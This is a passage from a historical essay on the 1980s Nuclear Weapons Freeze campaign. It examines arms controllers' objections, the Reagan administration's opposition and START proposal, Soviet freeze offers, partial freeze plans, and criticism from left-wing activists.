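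The campaign's argument therefore works well for explosions and flight tests, but much less well for production. Warnke, who supported the Freeze, said he could not claim without reservation that a more comprehensive treaty was easier to verify, because nobody had yet worked out procedures for a production ban.

Some politicians were impatient with this attention to detail. Senator Alan Cranston of California told Time that the American and Soviet leaders should sit down and agree to stop, with no agenda prepared by their staffs. "We cannot let infinite detail get in the way," he said. An arms controller would have answered that each side's confidence that the other had stopped depended on those details.

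### SALT II as the available alternative

Unlike the Freeze, SALT II was already a signed treaty, with agreed definitions and limits that both governments were largely observing. Miller suggested that relying on it might be the only way to get any kind of nuclear freeze in the short term. The critics who favored this approach feared that a long and possibly fruitless freeze negotiation would use up the effort needed to ratify SALT II or an updated version.

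Cyrus Vance, Carter's former secretary of state, thought the SALT II treaty would not survive indefinitely without ratification. He told Time that both governments would come under pressure to stop observing it. He suspected, for example, that the Soviets might add a third stage to the SS-20, turning it into an intercontinental missile that SALT prohibited. He wanted the United States to return quickly to SALT II and then seek further reductions, while also negotiating over nuclear and conventional forces in Europe.

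It is harder to show that the Freeze took support away from SALT II. The treaty had stalled in the Senate, where ratification needed a two-thirds vote, before most Americans had heard of the Freeze. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, and although he promised in May 1982 not to undercut it, he did not ask the Senate to approve it. SALT II had already been negotiated, but it faced the same political obstacle as the Freeze because Reagan opposed both.

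Campaigners also doubted that SALT II could attract a movement of its own. Dorothy Eldridge, who led the New Jersey branch of the antinuclear group SANE, said the treaty's pros and cons were so technical that most citizens "could only shrug and leave it to the experts", and that the experts had caused the trouble. The Federation of American Scientists thought arms controllers should welcome the new support. It said in 1982 that they would "have to scramble to catch up", and asked what treaties they might draw up with so much of the public behind them.

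The Freeze could not have diverted people from ratifying SALT II in 1982, because no one was making a serious effort to ratify it. The experts who worried about diversion had a better case if they were thinking further ahead. A future president who supported arms control might have found it much easier to revive SALT II than to achieve a comprehensive freeze, but might then have faced supporters who considered the treaty too little.

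### A freeze without reductions

Some arms controllers complained that the Freeze, though it seemed radical, would not remove a single weapon. The campaign wanted reductions afterward, but the initial agreement would not require them, whereas SALT II did. In March 1982 the American press put the Soviet Union at 2,498 strategic missiles and bombers and the United States at 1,944. On those figures, the treaty's final ceiling of 2,250 would have made the Soviets retire about 250 and the Americans none.

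The SALT ceilings were also equal for both countries, so later negotiators could simply lower them. A freeze would have preserved the differences between the two forces, with the Soviet Union ahead in land-based missiles and the United States ahead in submarine warheads and bombers. Negotiators would then have had to decide how many land-based missiles were worth a given number of submarine warheads or bombers. And if Soviet leaders were content with the frozen levels, they might have had little reason to reduce them.

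In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, allies of the campaign, introduced a resolution that proposed cutting warheads and delivery systems "through annual percentages or equally effective means". Equal percentage cuts would have avoided some of the arguments about how to compare different weapons. But the resolution named no percentage or starting date, and it did not make the freeze depend on an agreement to reduce weapons.

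Miller thought the worry about Soviet incentives was reasonable but uncertain. The Soviets might still want to save money, improve their standing in Western Europe, or reduce their risk of destruction. A mutual freeze would also have deprived them of the bargaining power they gained from their own continued production.

SALT II has the better record on reducing launchers. The comparison is less favorable for warheads, because the treaty let both countries keep adding them. A freeze would have kept more old missiles but stopped the additions. Which was better depended partly on whether the new weapons would have made war more or less likely, and the arms controllers disagreed about that.

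### The danger of disappointment

By the end of 1982, the split between the movement and the profession was so wide that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a conference about it. From January 13 to 15, 1983, campaigners met arms control specialists, government officials and leaders of public interest groups. The organizers, who included Miller's center at Harvard, hoped to settle some differences and agree on what work still needed doing. Miller (1984) edited the papers as *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control*.

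The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control* says in its account of the conference that much of the profession was skeptical of the movement. Specialists insisted that the proposal would take "many years at best", too long to give its supporters the quick, visible results they expected. Other critics feared that those expectations would also weaken public support for more modest agreements. A voter who had worked for a complete halt might have little interest in a ceiling on cruise missiles.

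The Harvard group made a similar argument about world government. In a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Nukes Without Illusions*, they wrote that it would be a tragedy to miss practical progress "because our goals were set too high". The Freeze was a far smaller goal than world government, but arms controllers who doubted that anyone could negotiate it had the same worry.

The arms controllers were probably right that many supporters underestimated the difficulty of a freeze. Forsberg had planned a campaign of several years, but a person signing a petition for an immediate halt might not have known that. Their argument was weaker because limited agreements had already disappointed people. The National Academies attributed the movement's rapid growth partly to frustration over the lack of progress in negotiations. After more than a decade of SALT, arms controllers could hardly promise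 that returning to it would keep the public interested.

### Whether Moscow would have agreed

Miller expected the Soviets to dislike the details of a freeze for many of the same reasons as the Americans. A freeze would have preserved Soviet weaknesses and stopped weapons that Soviet planners wanted. The Kremlin faced no public campaign that could force it to negotiate.

Soviet leaders spoke warmly of a freeze throughout 1982. On March 16 Brezhnev announced that his country had stopped deploying medium-range missiles in its European territory. The halt would last until the two sides reached an agreement or NATO began to deploy its own new missiles. The Soviet Union already had about 300 SS-20s, up from 100 in 1979. Edwin Meese, the White House counselor, compared the offer to a football team wanting to freeze the score when it is ahead 50 to 0. Reagan called Brezhnev's statements part of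 a propaganda campaign.

In May Brezhnev called for a freeze on strategic weapons "as soon as the talks begin". He wanted to hold their numbers steady and restrict modernization as far as possible, which was less than the complete ban Forsberg proposed. In June he told a United Nations session on disarmament that the idea of a mutual freeze as a first step toward reductions "is close to the Soviet point of view". His successor, Yuri Andropov, repeated the call for a freeze during negotiations that November.

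The Soviet Union did not formally propose a comprehensive freeze until October 4, 1983. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko could not present it at the United Nations because American authorities had refused to let his plane land in New York after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Under the proposal, all nuclear powers would stop building up their arsenals, give up new types of weapons, suspend nuclear tests and tests of new missiles and aircraft, and end the production of fissile material for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could begin without the others. Both could still replace existing weapons and test existing types of missiles as part of normal operation.

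On December 15 the General Assembly adopted the proposal by 84 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. The administration and some other critics dismissed it as propaganda aimed at antinuclear opinion around the world, though some saw it as a possible opening for talks.

The timing supports the view that the proposal was propaganda. NATO was about to deploy its missiles, and the Soviet Union badly needed better publicity. It also gave up nothing by winning a General Assembly vote, because the vote could not bind either superpower. But a government can use a proposal as propaganda and still be willing to carry it out. American campaigners pointed out that Moscow had good reasons to want a freeze, which would have saved money and stopped a new generation of accurate American missiles, a technology in which the United States was several years ahead.

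Inspection would probably have been the hardest part. The Soviets said both countries could monitor a freeze with national technical means and the joint commission that handled SALT disputes, with further cooperation "if necessary". They did not say whether that cooperation would include inspectors inside warhead plants. Soviet experts speaking unofficially said negotiators should first try to freeze as much as possible and discuss something narrower if that failed. At the strategic arms talks, Soviet negotiators combined their calls for a freeze with the familiar SALT approach. This suggests Moscow would have accepted a limited freeze more readily than Forsberg's full version, as Miller and the Harvard group would have expected. The Reagan administration did not negotiate on either version.

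## The Reagan administration's case for reductions first

The Reagan administration opposed a freeze because it believed the Soviet Union was ahead and would have no reason to give up its lead once the United States stopped building. Like the arms controllers, its officials said they wanted negotiated limits. But most arms controllers thought SALT II was a useful treaty that the Senate should have approved, while many who took office with Reagan thought it was a bad one.

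Kenneth Adelman, who became director of the arms control agency in 1983, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Kenneth Adelman* (1987) that Reagan's team thought the country had come to look weak, partly because of SALT II. Adelman had belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of hardliners, mostly Democrats, who had organized around the time of Carter's election and believed that a strong military kept the country out of danger. Reagan chose Edward Rowny, a retired general who had vocally opposed SALT II, to lead the American delegation at START. One official quoted in Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* thought it "far fetched" to imagine Rowny signing an agreement with the Russians.

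Heritage Foundation analyst Jeffrey Barlow set out the conservative objections to the treaty in the foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982). He argued that Moscow could meet the ceilings by discarding its oldest launchers while keeping its SS-18s, the very large missiles that threatened American silos, and that the Backfire bomber would not count toward them. Forsberg had made a similar complaint and concluded that both countries should stop building weapons, but the administration concluded that the United States should build until Moscow accepted a better treaty.

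Early in his term, Reagan ordered a review of arms control policy "to learn the lessons of the past" and said he was ready to negotiate deep reductions (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Some conservatives disliked even his promise not to undercut SALT II. In a letter now in the Reagan Library, a group of them objected to a Senate resolution that apparently had administration support and would have committed the country to keep observing the treaty.

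### Why reductions had to come first

Reagan made the case himself on March 31, 1982, at his first evening news conference. A reporter asked why he did not seek an immediate freeze and then reductions. He answered that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", which would make a freeze disadvantageous and even dangerous (transcript, Reagan Library, 1982). He added that under a freeze the Soviets would have no incentive to meet and reduce their weapons.

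No recent president had conceded so much, and State Department officials began to back away from the remark the next day. Richard Burt, director of the department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, told CBS that the president had really said the Soviets had the momentum. But Reagan returned to the point in a radio address on April 17 (Reagan Library, 1982). He said a freeze "would be fine if we were equal in strategic capability", but that the two countries were not equal.

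Most of Reagan's argument therefore depended on a Soviet lead that many experts disputed. At the Federation of American Scientists hearing, Robert Dean of the State Department said that even a limited lead might matter because the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend its European allies. If Soviet leaders doubted that the American arsenal was adequate to keep that promise, Dean said, American protestations would not mean much. Similarly, many of the people who worried about vulnerable silos were, as Lowenthal and Freedman explained, perhaps less afraid of an attack than of the political leverage Moscow might gain from being able to launch one.

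The administration also argued that a freeze would remove Moscow's incentive to reduce its arsenal, and its best example was medium-range missiles in Europe. Reagan said Moscow had not talked of reducing its own until the NATO allies asked for American ones to counter them. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union gave up all its medium-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. A freeze in 1982 would have cancelled the deployment without getting anything in return. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," said Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State.

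This was probably the administration's strongest point, because it held even if the two countries were equal overall. Campaigners could answer that American submarines and bombers would still protect Europe, but the allies had asked for the new missiles in 1979 despite already having that protection.

Barlow gave two examples in his longer Heritage Foundation paper to show that Moscow traded only when it got something in return. In 1972 it agreed to limit missile defenses to prevent a more advanced American system. In 1980 it agreed to talks on missiles in Europe only after NATO had decided to deploy its own. If the United States accepted inferiority, he argued, it would have nothing comparable to offer.

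The administration also objected to how a freeze would affect the talks. Some proposals would have merged the negotiations on European and strategic weapons, making both more complicated. Officials feared that congressional resolutions would show the Soviets what Congress was likely to accept, or encourage them to bypass the negotiators and appeal directly to the American public. Nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government, but that would be true of almost any public debate about arms control in a democracy.

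### A freeze after reductions

The White House asked Congress to reject an immediate freeze and helped draft an alternative, which Jackson and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, introduced on March 30, 1982. The Jackson-Warner resolution called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". Neither country would have to stop building until the two had agreed on reductions, so the United States could go ahead with its missiles in Europe and its new strategic weapons. Reagan endorsed the resolution at his news conference the next day. It had 61 sponsors in the Senate, while the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution for an immediate freeze had about 20 Senate supporters.

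Both resolutions contained the word "freeze", so Lowenthal and Freedman thought the argument had become less about whether to have a freeze than about whether it should come before or after reductions. The order mattered a great deal in practice, because under Jackson-Warner the Soviet Union could also keep building during the talks. Kennedy called Reagan's approach "voodoo arms control", and critics pointed out that continued building would make reductions harder.

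On May 9 Reagan announced his proposal for START. In the first phase, each side would cut the warheads on its ballistic missiles by at least a third, to about 5,000. No more than half of these could be on land-based missiles, and each side could keep only 850 ballistic missiles in total. A second phase would set equal ceilings on other elements, including throw-weight, the total payload that each side's missiles could carry. The proposed cuts were much deeper than those SALT II required.

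The cuts would have fallen unevenly, however. Reagan wanted to start with land-based missiles, the main Soviet strength, and the first phase did not limit bombers, where the United States was ahead. Warnke told the September hearing that the American proposal reportedly allowed only 110 SS-18s and 210 SS-19s, another large missile. He called this "pretty drastic medicine" for Moscow and said the United States could not offer to negotiate only about the weapons it wanted to control.

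Many people doubted that the administration wanted an agreement. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, cited in Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, wrote that most observers saw START and the zero option as attempts to stalemate arms control. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested "STALL" as a better acronym than START. The appointment of Rowny and the long delay before talks began gave the doubters some reason for suspicion. But an extreme opening position can also be sincere, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to eliminate their medium-range missiles.

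### Whether building gave negotiators leverage

People who wanted to keep building during the talks often described the new weapons as bargaining chips that the United States could trade for Soviet weapons. Warnke disagreed. He cited Gerard Smith, who had led the American side in the first SALT talks, for the view that a negotiator's leverage comes mainly from weapons the country could build. Once the country has built them, the threat to do so is no longer much use. Warnke thought this was especially true of ground- and ship-launched cruise missiles.

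Barlow's own examples fit Warnke's argument fairly well. The United States had not fully deployed its missile defense when Moscow agreed to limits in 1972, and NATO had only announced its new missiles when Moscow agreed to talk about them in 1980. In both cases the Soviets responded to weapons the other side planned to deploy.

But a threat to build works only if the other side believes it. Under a freeze, the United States would still have had its factories and engineers, but it could have used them only by abandoning the agreement. Soviet leaders might well have doubted that a president would do that just because talks on reductions were going slowly. Warnke's argument is therefore stronger as a case against rushing new weapons into service than as a case for a freeze lasting five or ten years.

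Adelman thought that events had settled the question, saying in 1987 that there was "no way at all" to have reached the agreement on medium-range missiles without the American deployments that began in 1983. The agreement counts against Warnke's position, since ground-launched cruise missiles were among the weapons the two sides gave up after NATO had deployed them. But the Soviet leadership had also changed by then, so the agreement does not prove that the deployments were necessary.

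It was also unclear whether the administration would give up the weapons it called leverage. Von Hippel asked Dean whether the MX and the missiles for Europe were negotiable if Moscow accepted the American proposals. Dean replied that the president had said everything was negotiable, but that there was "an objective need" to modernize. He said that the country had to keep its land-based missiles and that this pointed to deploying the MX.

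It is hard to see how the MX could have been both necessary and available for trade. If the United States needed the missile whatever the Soviets did, Soviet concessions could not prevent its deployment. Dean could have said that deep Soviet cuts would make the MX unnecessary, but he did not go that far.

He also told von Hippel that the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II were designed far more to survive an attack than to destroy silos. Von Hippel answered that the ability to destroy silos was the main difference between the Trident II and the missile before it. Earlier that year, the administration had proposed putting the first 40 MX missiles in existing silos, the same kind it said the Soviets could destroy, but the Senate Armed Services Committee refused to fund the plan.

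### The White House campaign against the Freeze

Maar found in the Reagan Library's records that officials took the movement very seriously by the spring of 1982. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in April that the freeze issue might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". His colleagues were collecting information about the campaign, and Clark wanted to keep the activists from finding out. They were also watching Ground Zero Week, a series of talks, films and vigils about nuclear war held in 650 communities. Its organizer was Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official. A staff member who prepared a briefing on him called the group "a force to be reckoned with".

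On April 16 Red Cavaney, a White House aide, sent a memo to Michael Deaver, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Cavaney expected large demonstrations that summer and thought the issue might crowd out every public debate except the one about jobs. He thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralize the movement completely, so he proposed to limit its influence. A working group would explain the complexities of the subject through the press, with help from friendly think tanks. Cavaney advised against mocking supporters of the Freeze, because many held their view on moral grounds.

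James Cicconi, an assistant to Chief of Staff James Baker, wanted the administration to adopt the language of a freeze. Otherwise, he wrote, it would not win over any significant part of the movement. By late May David Gergen, who handled communications, and Robert McFarlane of the National Security Council were leading a "Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues" to coordinate opposition to the freeze. On June 12 nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to support a freeze.

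That fall the administration tried to defeat freeze measures on state ballots. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House Office of Public Liaison, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort". Its staff called and wrote to the governor, sent senior officials to speak, and placed articles in newspapers. Elsewhere the White House worked with local coalitions. Its files in the Reagan Library include a statement from an outside committee, whose spokesman said a governor seemed to have been misled about the nuclear balance. The spokesman hoped the facts would change the governor's mind.

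Religious voters particularly worried the administration. Reagan had narrowly won the Catholic vote in 1980, and in November 1982 the Catholic bishops debated a draft letter that condemned the arms race. Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic in the Education Department, had already urged Baker to "seize the peace initiative in Catholic Circles". That August, Reagan told a Catholic audience in Hartford that the movement's ideas were "obsolete" and "sterile". An anonymous memo that circulated in December suggested using Reagan's opposition to abortion to draw Catholics away from the bishops. In public, officials stayed polite and claimed to agree with everything in the bishops' letter.

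Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech to evangelicals in Orlando the following March. He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". He had reason to argue against a freeze there, since a Gallup poll had found that evangelicals favored one by more than three to one.

In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. White House staff listed 26 possible responses and did not dispute the film's picture of nuclear war. Gergen wanted people to ask how to prevent such a war and to conclude that they should support Reagan's policies of deterrence and arms reduction. Cavaney had recommended a similar approach a year and a half earlier.

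### The charge that foreign agents were behind it

Reagan departed from that approach at a press conference in November 1982, when a reporter asked him for evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement. He replied that there was "plenty of evidence". He called the overwhelming majority of supporters sincere, but said that foreign agents had been sent to help "instigate" the movement and keep it going, and he mentioned the organization of the big demonstration in New York. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed his answer beside a reply from Forsberg.

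Forsberg believed that Reagan's main source for alleging Soviet influence on the freeze campaign was a recent Reader's Digest article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (Barron, 1982). Barron claimed that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had drawn millions of patriotic people into a campaign to make the United States give up new weapons. Barron relied heavily on Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer who had defected from Tokyo in late 1979. Levchenko could describe how the KGB used forged documents and front organizations, but he had defected several months before Forsberg published the Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race, so he could hardly have seen the KGB at work in her campaign.

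Barron had a better case about Europe. He described how the World Peace Council, which Moscow controlled and funded, had promoted protests in 1977 against the neutron bomb, designed to kill mainly by radiation. Most of the protesters in West Germany and the Netherlands were not communists. The European movement against NATO's new missiles also had some communist help, although Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability* reported no concrete evidence that Moscow was funding pacifist groups on a large scale.

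Forsberg found only three specific allegations against the American campaign in Barron's Reader's Digest article, and answered each. The first was that the founding conference in March 1981 came a month after Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech. She replied that the Call had come out in April 1980 and that planning for the conference had begun that September. The second was that two Soviet guests had attended the conference. Forsberg answered that they gave a short public talk on how Moscow might respond to a freeze, were not enthusiastic about the idea, and urged the Americans to ratify SALT II instead. The third was that Terry Provance of the American Friends Service Committee had gone to the first meeting of a pro-Soviet peace group. Forsberg said he stayed two hours, to make sure that his own organization was not involved.

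Her dates are a good answer to the claim that Moscow started the campaign. They do not rule out Soviet attempts to influence it, and she did not claim otherwise. Soviet newspapers praised the movement and used it against Reagan, but a foreign government can welcome a movement without controlling it, and Reagan offered no evidence of control.

Even Barlow, who thought the Freeze was dangerous and useful to Soviet propagandists, did not claim that Moscow had created it. In *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), published six months before Reagan's press conference, he wrote that the American campaign was related to the European movement but that "its roots are American".

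## Experts who backed the Freeze and radicals who distrusted it

Reagan's charge of foreign involvement was also awkward because a former director of the CIA had endorsed a freeze. William Colby, who had run the agency under Nixon and Ford, was on a list the Federation of American Scientists printed in April 1982. Some members of Congress would not support the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution because they thought it unworkable, so the Federation named 20 people with arms control experience who had endorsed it. Forsberg, Warnke and von Hippel were among them, as was Morton Halperin, who had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling two decades earlier. The list also included George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, former science advisers to Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy, and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

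Signing the resolution committed these people to rather little. It called on the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, so a signer could still disagree with Forsberg about what should stop first or how soon.

### What the endorsers wanted

Some experts wanted the halt itself. Christopher Paine, who worked for the Federation of American Scientists and had addressed the campaign's national conference in Denver, made their case at the Federation's March 1983 hearing. He argued that many of the "technical" limits on arms control were really political judgments, because people who think a small Soviet gain could change world affairs will insist on detecting every improvement to a Soviet missile. Paine thought the arms race was more dangerous than any likely imbalance, so he would accept some uncertainty about small violations in return for stopping it, according to the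 Federation's record.

Colby was less particular about the type of agreement. According to a Baltimore Sun report filed with the CIA's *Response to USA Institute on Proposed Arms Control Topics* (1982), he said on June 28 that the United States could adequately verify either a freeze or an arms limitation agreement. Another press report, *Former CIA Chief Supports Arms Freeze*, gives as one of his reasons that any agreement would let Washington demand an explanation of suspicious Soviet activity, which it could not do without one. This argument would apply to SALT II as well as to Forsberg's proposal.

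Admiral Noel Gayler, a former director of the National Security Agency, wanted much more than a freeze. In March 1982, Time named him among the supporters of a bilateral freeze. The following February, he urged the United States and the Soviet Union to dismantle most of their nuclear weapons and keep some as a deterrent, according to NZPA's *Admiral's call* (1983). He also wanted Washington to promise never to respond to a conventional Soviet attack with nuclear weapons.

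George Ball, under secretary of state in the 1960s, seems to have mainly wanted to get talks started, and he worried about the NATO alliance. In a paperback edited by aides to Senator Kennedy, he warned that demonstrations in Europe would keep growing until serious negotiations began, and that protest at home might become "more strident and less responsible". He valued the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution as a responsible outlet for this feeling. The anarchist newspaper Fifth Estate quoted him at length, with disgust, in *The Nuclear Freeze* (1982).

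Time thought the movement's central purpose was to press the administration to negotiate. It reported that some supporters secretly hoped Reagan would take over the issue by negotiating with the Soviets, because only a president with his reputation could make such a deal, as only Nixon could have gone to China. The opening of START in June 1982 was already a partial success for anyone with that aim, but it settled very little for Paine or Forsberg, because both countries were still building nuclear weapons.

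The Freeze appealed to von Hippel for both professional and political reasons. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) records his recollection that an older generation of physicists had dominated the field until the movement gave him a way in. He found the Freeze exciting because it started a political debate and got Congress's attention. He then looked for a part of the proposal he could analyze.

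### Warnke's version

Warnke told the September 1982 hearing that he completely supported a freeze, which he called "the logical goal" of strategic arms talks. He disagreed with opponents who considered it a radical departure. He also denied that it was a magical alternative to "serious, tough, step-by-step negotiations", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

This followed from his objection to Reagan's START proposal, which was that Washington could not negotiate only about the weapons it wanted to control. Once both countries had opened everything to negotiation, he said, they were "really looking toward a freeze". This view had some precedent. The National Academies pointed out that SALT I, SALT II and the proposed test ban were all partial freezes.

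Warnke was willing to make exceptions. The Navy was already deploying the Trident I submarine missile, and he saw no harm in letting it replace land-based missiles as long as the overall ceilings were coming down. He preferred to ban the more accurate Trident II and its Soviet counterpart, but he thought negotiators would have to settle such questions as they went. He believed they should start from a presumption against testing, producing or deploying any new missile.

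This would still have been a large change from SALT, which let a country build whatever the treaty did not limit. Under Warnke's rule, a country could build a new missile only if negotiators had agreed to an exception. But if the exceptions took years to settle and nothing stopped in the meantime, his approach would have had the same weakness Forsberg saw in SALT. He answered this only in part, by saying talks went faster when governments wanted an agreement.

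### Partial freezes

Von Hippel had proposed to Garwin a package of SALT II, a test ban and a cutoff of fissile material for weapons. This was a way to start sooner, and specialists could use Garwin's two years of study to find out what else to add. The cutoff was the least advanced of the three measures.

President Eisenhower had proposed the production cutoff in 1956, but the Soviet Union refused. Von Hippel later called the offer somewhat cynical, because the United States had far more material than the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s he believed the two stocks were comparable, and he found a way to check. Plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel release krypton-85 gas. He took German measurements of the gas in the atmosphere and subtracted what American and European plants had released. Nearly all the rest had to come from Soviet plutonium production. He published the results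 with David Albright and Barbara Levi in 1985. Soviet censors held up the Russian translation for almost two years, until Gorbachev approved it.

The cutoff would have done less than its name suggests, because the United States already had a large stock of material. It had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, and it recycled material from about a thousand old warheads a year into new ones. Feiveson and von Hippel estimated its plutonium stock at about 100 tonnes, enough for some 15,000 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In an article printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT II* (1982), they conceded that a cutoff alone would not stop the production of more powerful warheads, or even a modest increase in their number. But it would have capped the total and blocked the Energy Department's plan to nearly triple plutonium production.

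Anthony Fainberg, the Brookhaven specialist, thought this left too large a gap. He suggested that each country hand over part of its stock every year for storage and disposal, perhaps by burning it in special reactors.

Von Hippel's package would have kept two parts of the original demand, a ban on nuclear test explosions and a ban on producing new material for weapons. It would have let both countries continue testing and producing missiles. SALT II also permitted the MX, which the Air Force could presumably have armed with warheads of an already tested design. The package's effect therefore depended heavily on what the two governments added later.

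The Federation's own proposal of June 1982 dealt with the MX by cancelling each side's right under SALT II to build one new type of land-based missile. It would also have lowered the treaty's ceilings to the forces each country already had, and the two governments would have agreed in principle to cut the original limits in half over seven years. The proposal was meant to answer Reagan's objection that a freeze would leave Moscow with no reason to reduce its forces, because Moscow would accept the reductions at the same time as the freeze.

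The Federation admitted that the result would be "much less than a real freeze". The plan limited only the deployment of strategic missiles, so factories could keep producing them. It also left out battlefield weapons, aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and improvements to submarine missiles. The largest gap was cruise missiles. The Federation calculated that the United States would probably finish the seven years with 4,630 warheads on ballistic missiles and 3,360 cruise missiles on bombers, a total of nearly 8,000 before counting the bombs on its other aircraft. It had estimated the whole American strategic force of 1982 at about 9,000 warheads, so halving the launchers would have reduced the warheads only slightly.

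Albert Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, proposed a narrower halt, under which neither side would add or improve counterforce weapons during negotiations. The United States would then give up the MX and Trident II in return for larger Soviet reductions, and both countries would replace their multiple-warhead land missiles with new single-warhead ones. Gore shared the Freeze's aim of making a first strike less tempting, but his plan required both countries to build new missiles.

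Alton Frye, who chaired the Federation's hearings, moved further from the original demand. His plan would have let each country deploy a new, more survivable weapon if it eliminated two older ones. Because it allowed modernization, the plan was not a freeze. It was a forerunner of the build-down that senators proposed in 1983.

In April 1982, the Federation had sketched the version closest to Forsberg's, a "negotiator's pause" of about five years. It would still have covered testing, production and deployment, as far as each side could verify them. Soviet air defenses and antisubmarine weapons were unlikely to improve dangerously in five years. Existing missiles and bombers would last that long, so negotiators could postpone the difficult rules on replacing them. Forsberg had said much the same about a freeze of five or ten years. Even Paine, who argued for a comprehensive halt, drafted an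 agreement that allowed each side one new type of bomber.

### The case from the left

The experts' trimming confirmed what some radicals already suspected. Sidney Lens's *How Deep a Freeze?* (1982) gave the friendliest version of their criticism. Lens was a veteran peace activist whose 1976 article on nuclear strategy had helped bring about Mobilization for Survival, the coalition Forsberg addressed in Louisville. He supported the Freeze, but only as a first step toward abolishing nuclear weapons.

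Lens wrote that a freeze alone would leave some 30,000 American and 20,000 Soviet warheads in place, with the power of more than a million Hiroshima bombs. He thought it would barely reduce the danger. He also noted that the campaign's petition described the halt as a step toward reductions but proposed none, which made it weaker on this point than the resolution in Congress. He preferred another petition that called on the superpowers to destroy their stockpiles "progressively, but quickly".

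Supporters of SALT II also complained that a freeze would leave existing arsenals in place, although they wanted the Senate to approve a treaty that Lens had opposed. The complaint is accurate, but it rests on a comparison with disarmament, which neither superpower was about to undertake in 1982. Both were building more weapons. A halt would have kept thousands of accurate new warheads out of the arsenals planned for 1990, even though it would not have made anyone much safer than they already were.

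Other radicals worried about what the military would get in return for accepting a freeze. Seymour Melman, co-chairman of SANE, gave the Freeze critical support but predicted that the Pentagon would accept it only in exchange for a huge increase in everything else. Fifth Estate quoted his warning that victory could "taste of ashes". He cited the test ban of 1963, after which, he said, President Kennedy had bought off the generals with new weapons. Marcy Darnovsky (1982) gave a similar account in *Smile and say "Freeze"*, published in the newspaper of the Abalone Alliance, a Californian movement against nuclear power. She wrote that by the time anyone understood the terms of the bargain, the movement against testing had disappeared.

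Forsberg's plan to stop everything at once was a fair answer to Melman's fear about nuclear weapons, but it didn't cover conventional ones. His fear had some basis, because Kennedy's aides had written in their paperback that some of the savings from a freeze could go to conventional forces.

### Verification as an excuse

Lens also objected to the word "verifiable". He thought American governments had used verification as a pretext for three decades. The Baruch Plan of 1946 required the Soviets to admit inspectors before any disarmament began. By his account, Moscow accepted a Western disarmament plan in principle in 1955, but Eisenhower withdrew it and substituted inspection terms the Soviets could not accept. Lens believed satellites had since made the question of verification obsolete.

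Some American officials asked for more certainty than any treaty could provide. Von Hippel recalled telling a 1989 congressional hearing that inspectors could detect secret Soviet production of less than a ton of plutonium a year, under one percent of the existing stock. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defense official, replied that he would oppose a treaty if there was an ounce of uncertainty.

But Lens was wrong to think that satellites had solved the problem of verification, since they could not show what workers were assembling inside a warhead plant. His own goal would also have needed much stricter inspection than a freeze. A hundred hidden warheads would hardly matter while each country had more than 20,000, but they could matter enormously if no one else had any. And the Soviet government had its own reasons for keeping inspectors out, so American demands were not the only obstacle.

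Fifth Estate, by contrast, argued that campaigners who relied on satellites and spies to enforce a freeze would leave everyone's fate to the intelligence agencies of the governments that had built the weapons.

### Former officials as allies

Lens feared that the campaign could easily turn into an "arms control" effort. He pointed out that most of the senators and representatives who had endorsed the Freeze regularly voted for larger military budgets. Darnovsky wrote that she was "honored" to share a movement with former CIA directors and retired rear admirals, and that she had noticed "timidity by association".

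Fifth Estate went further and argued that the officials' motives disqualified them. It quoted Warnke telling a New York audience that an immediate freeze "would be much to our advantage because we're ahead", and that the Atlantic alliance was a cornerstone of national security. The paper also reported that Warnke received $1,200 for a peace symposium in Michigan, while Lens, who also criticized the officials, received $500.

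In spring 1983, after Warnke and Colby spoke at a Freeze rally in Washington, Fifth Estate charged that Democratic politicians and arms control professionals were manipulating the movement. It counted Forsberg among the professionals and suggested that she might become a negotiator for a Democratic president. The accusation was strange, because Forsberg had passed up a government career to advise activists.

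Warnke's motives matter less than the paper suggested. A mutual freeze required two governments to agree, and neither would sign unless it expected to benefit. Someone who supported a freeze because it helped the United States could still want it to happen. Such supporters might settle for something smaller, and the partial freezes are better evidence of that danger than anything Warnke said about NATO. Their sponsors had reduced the demand mostly to get an agreement sooner, which was not the reason the radicals gave.

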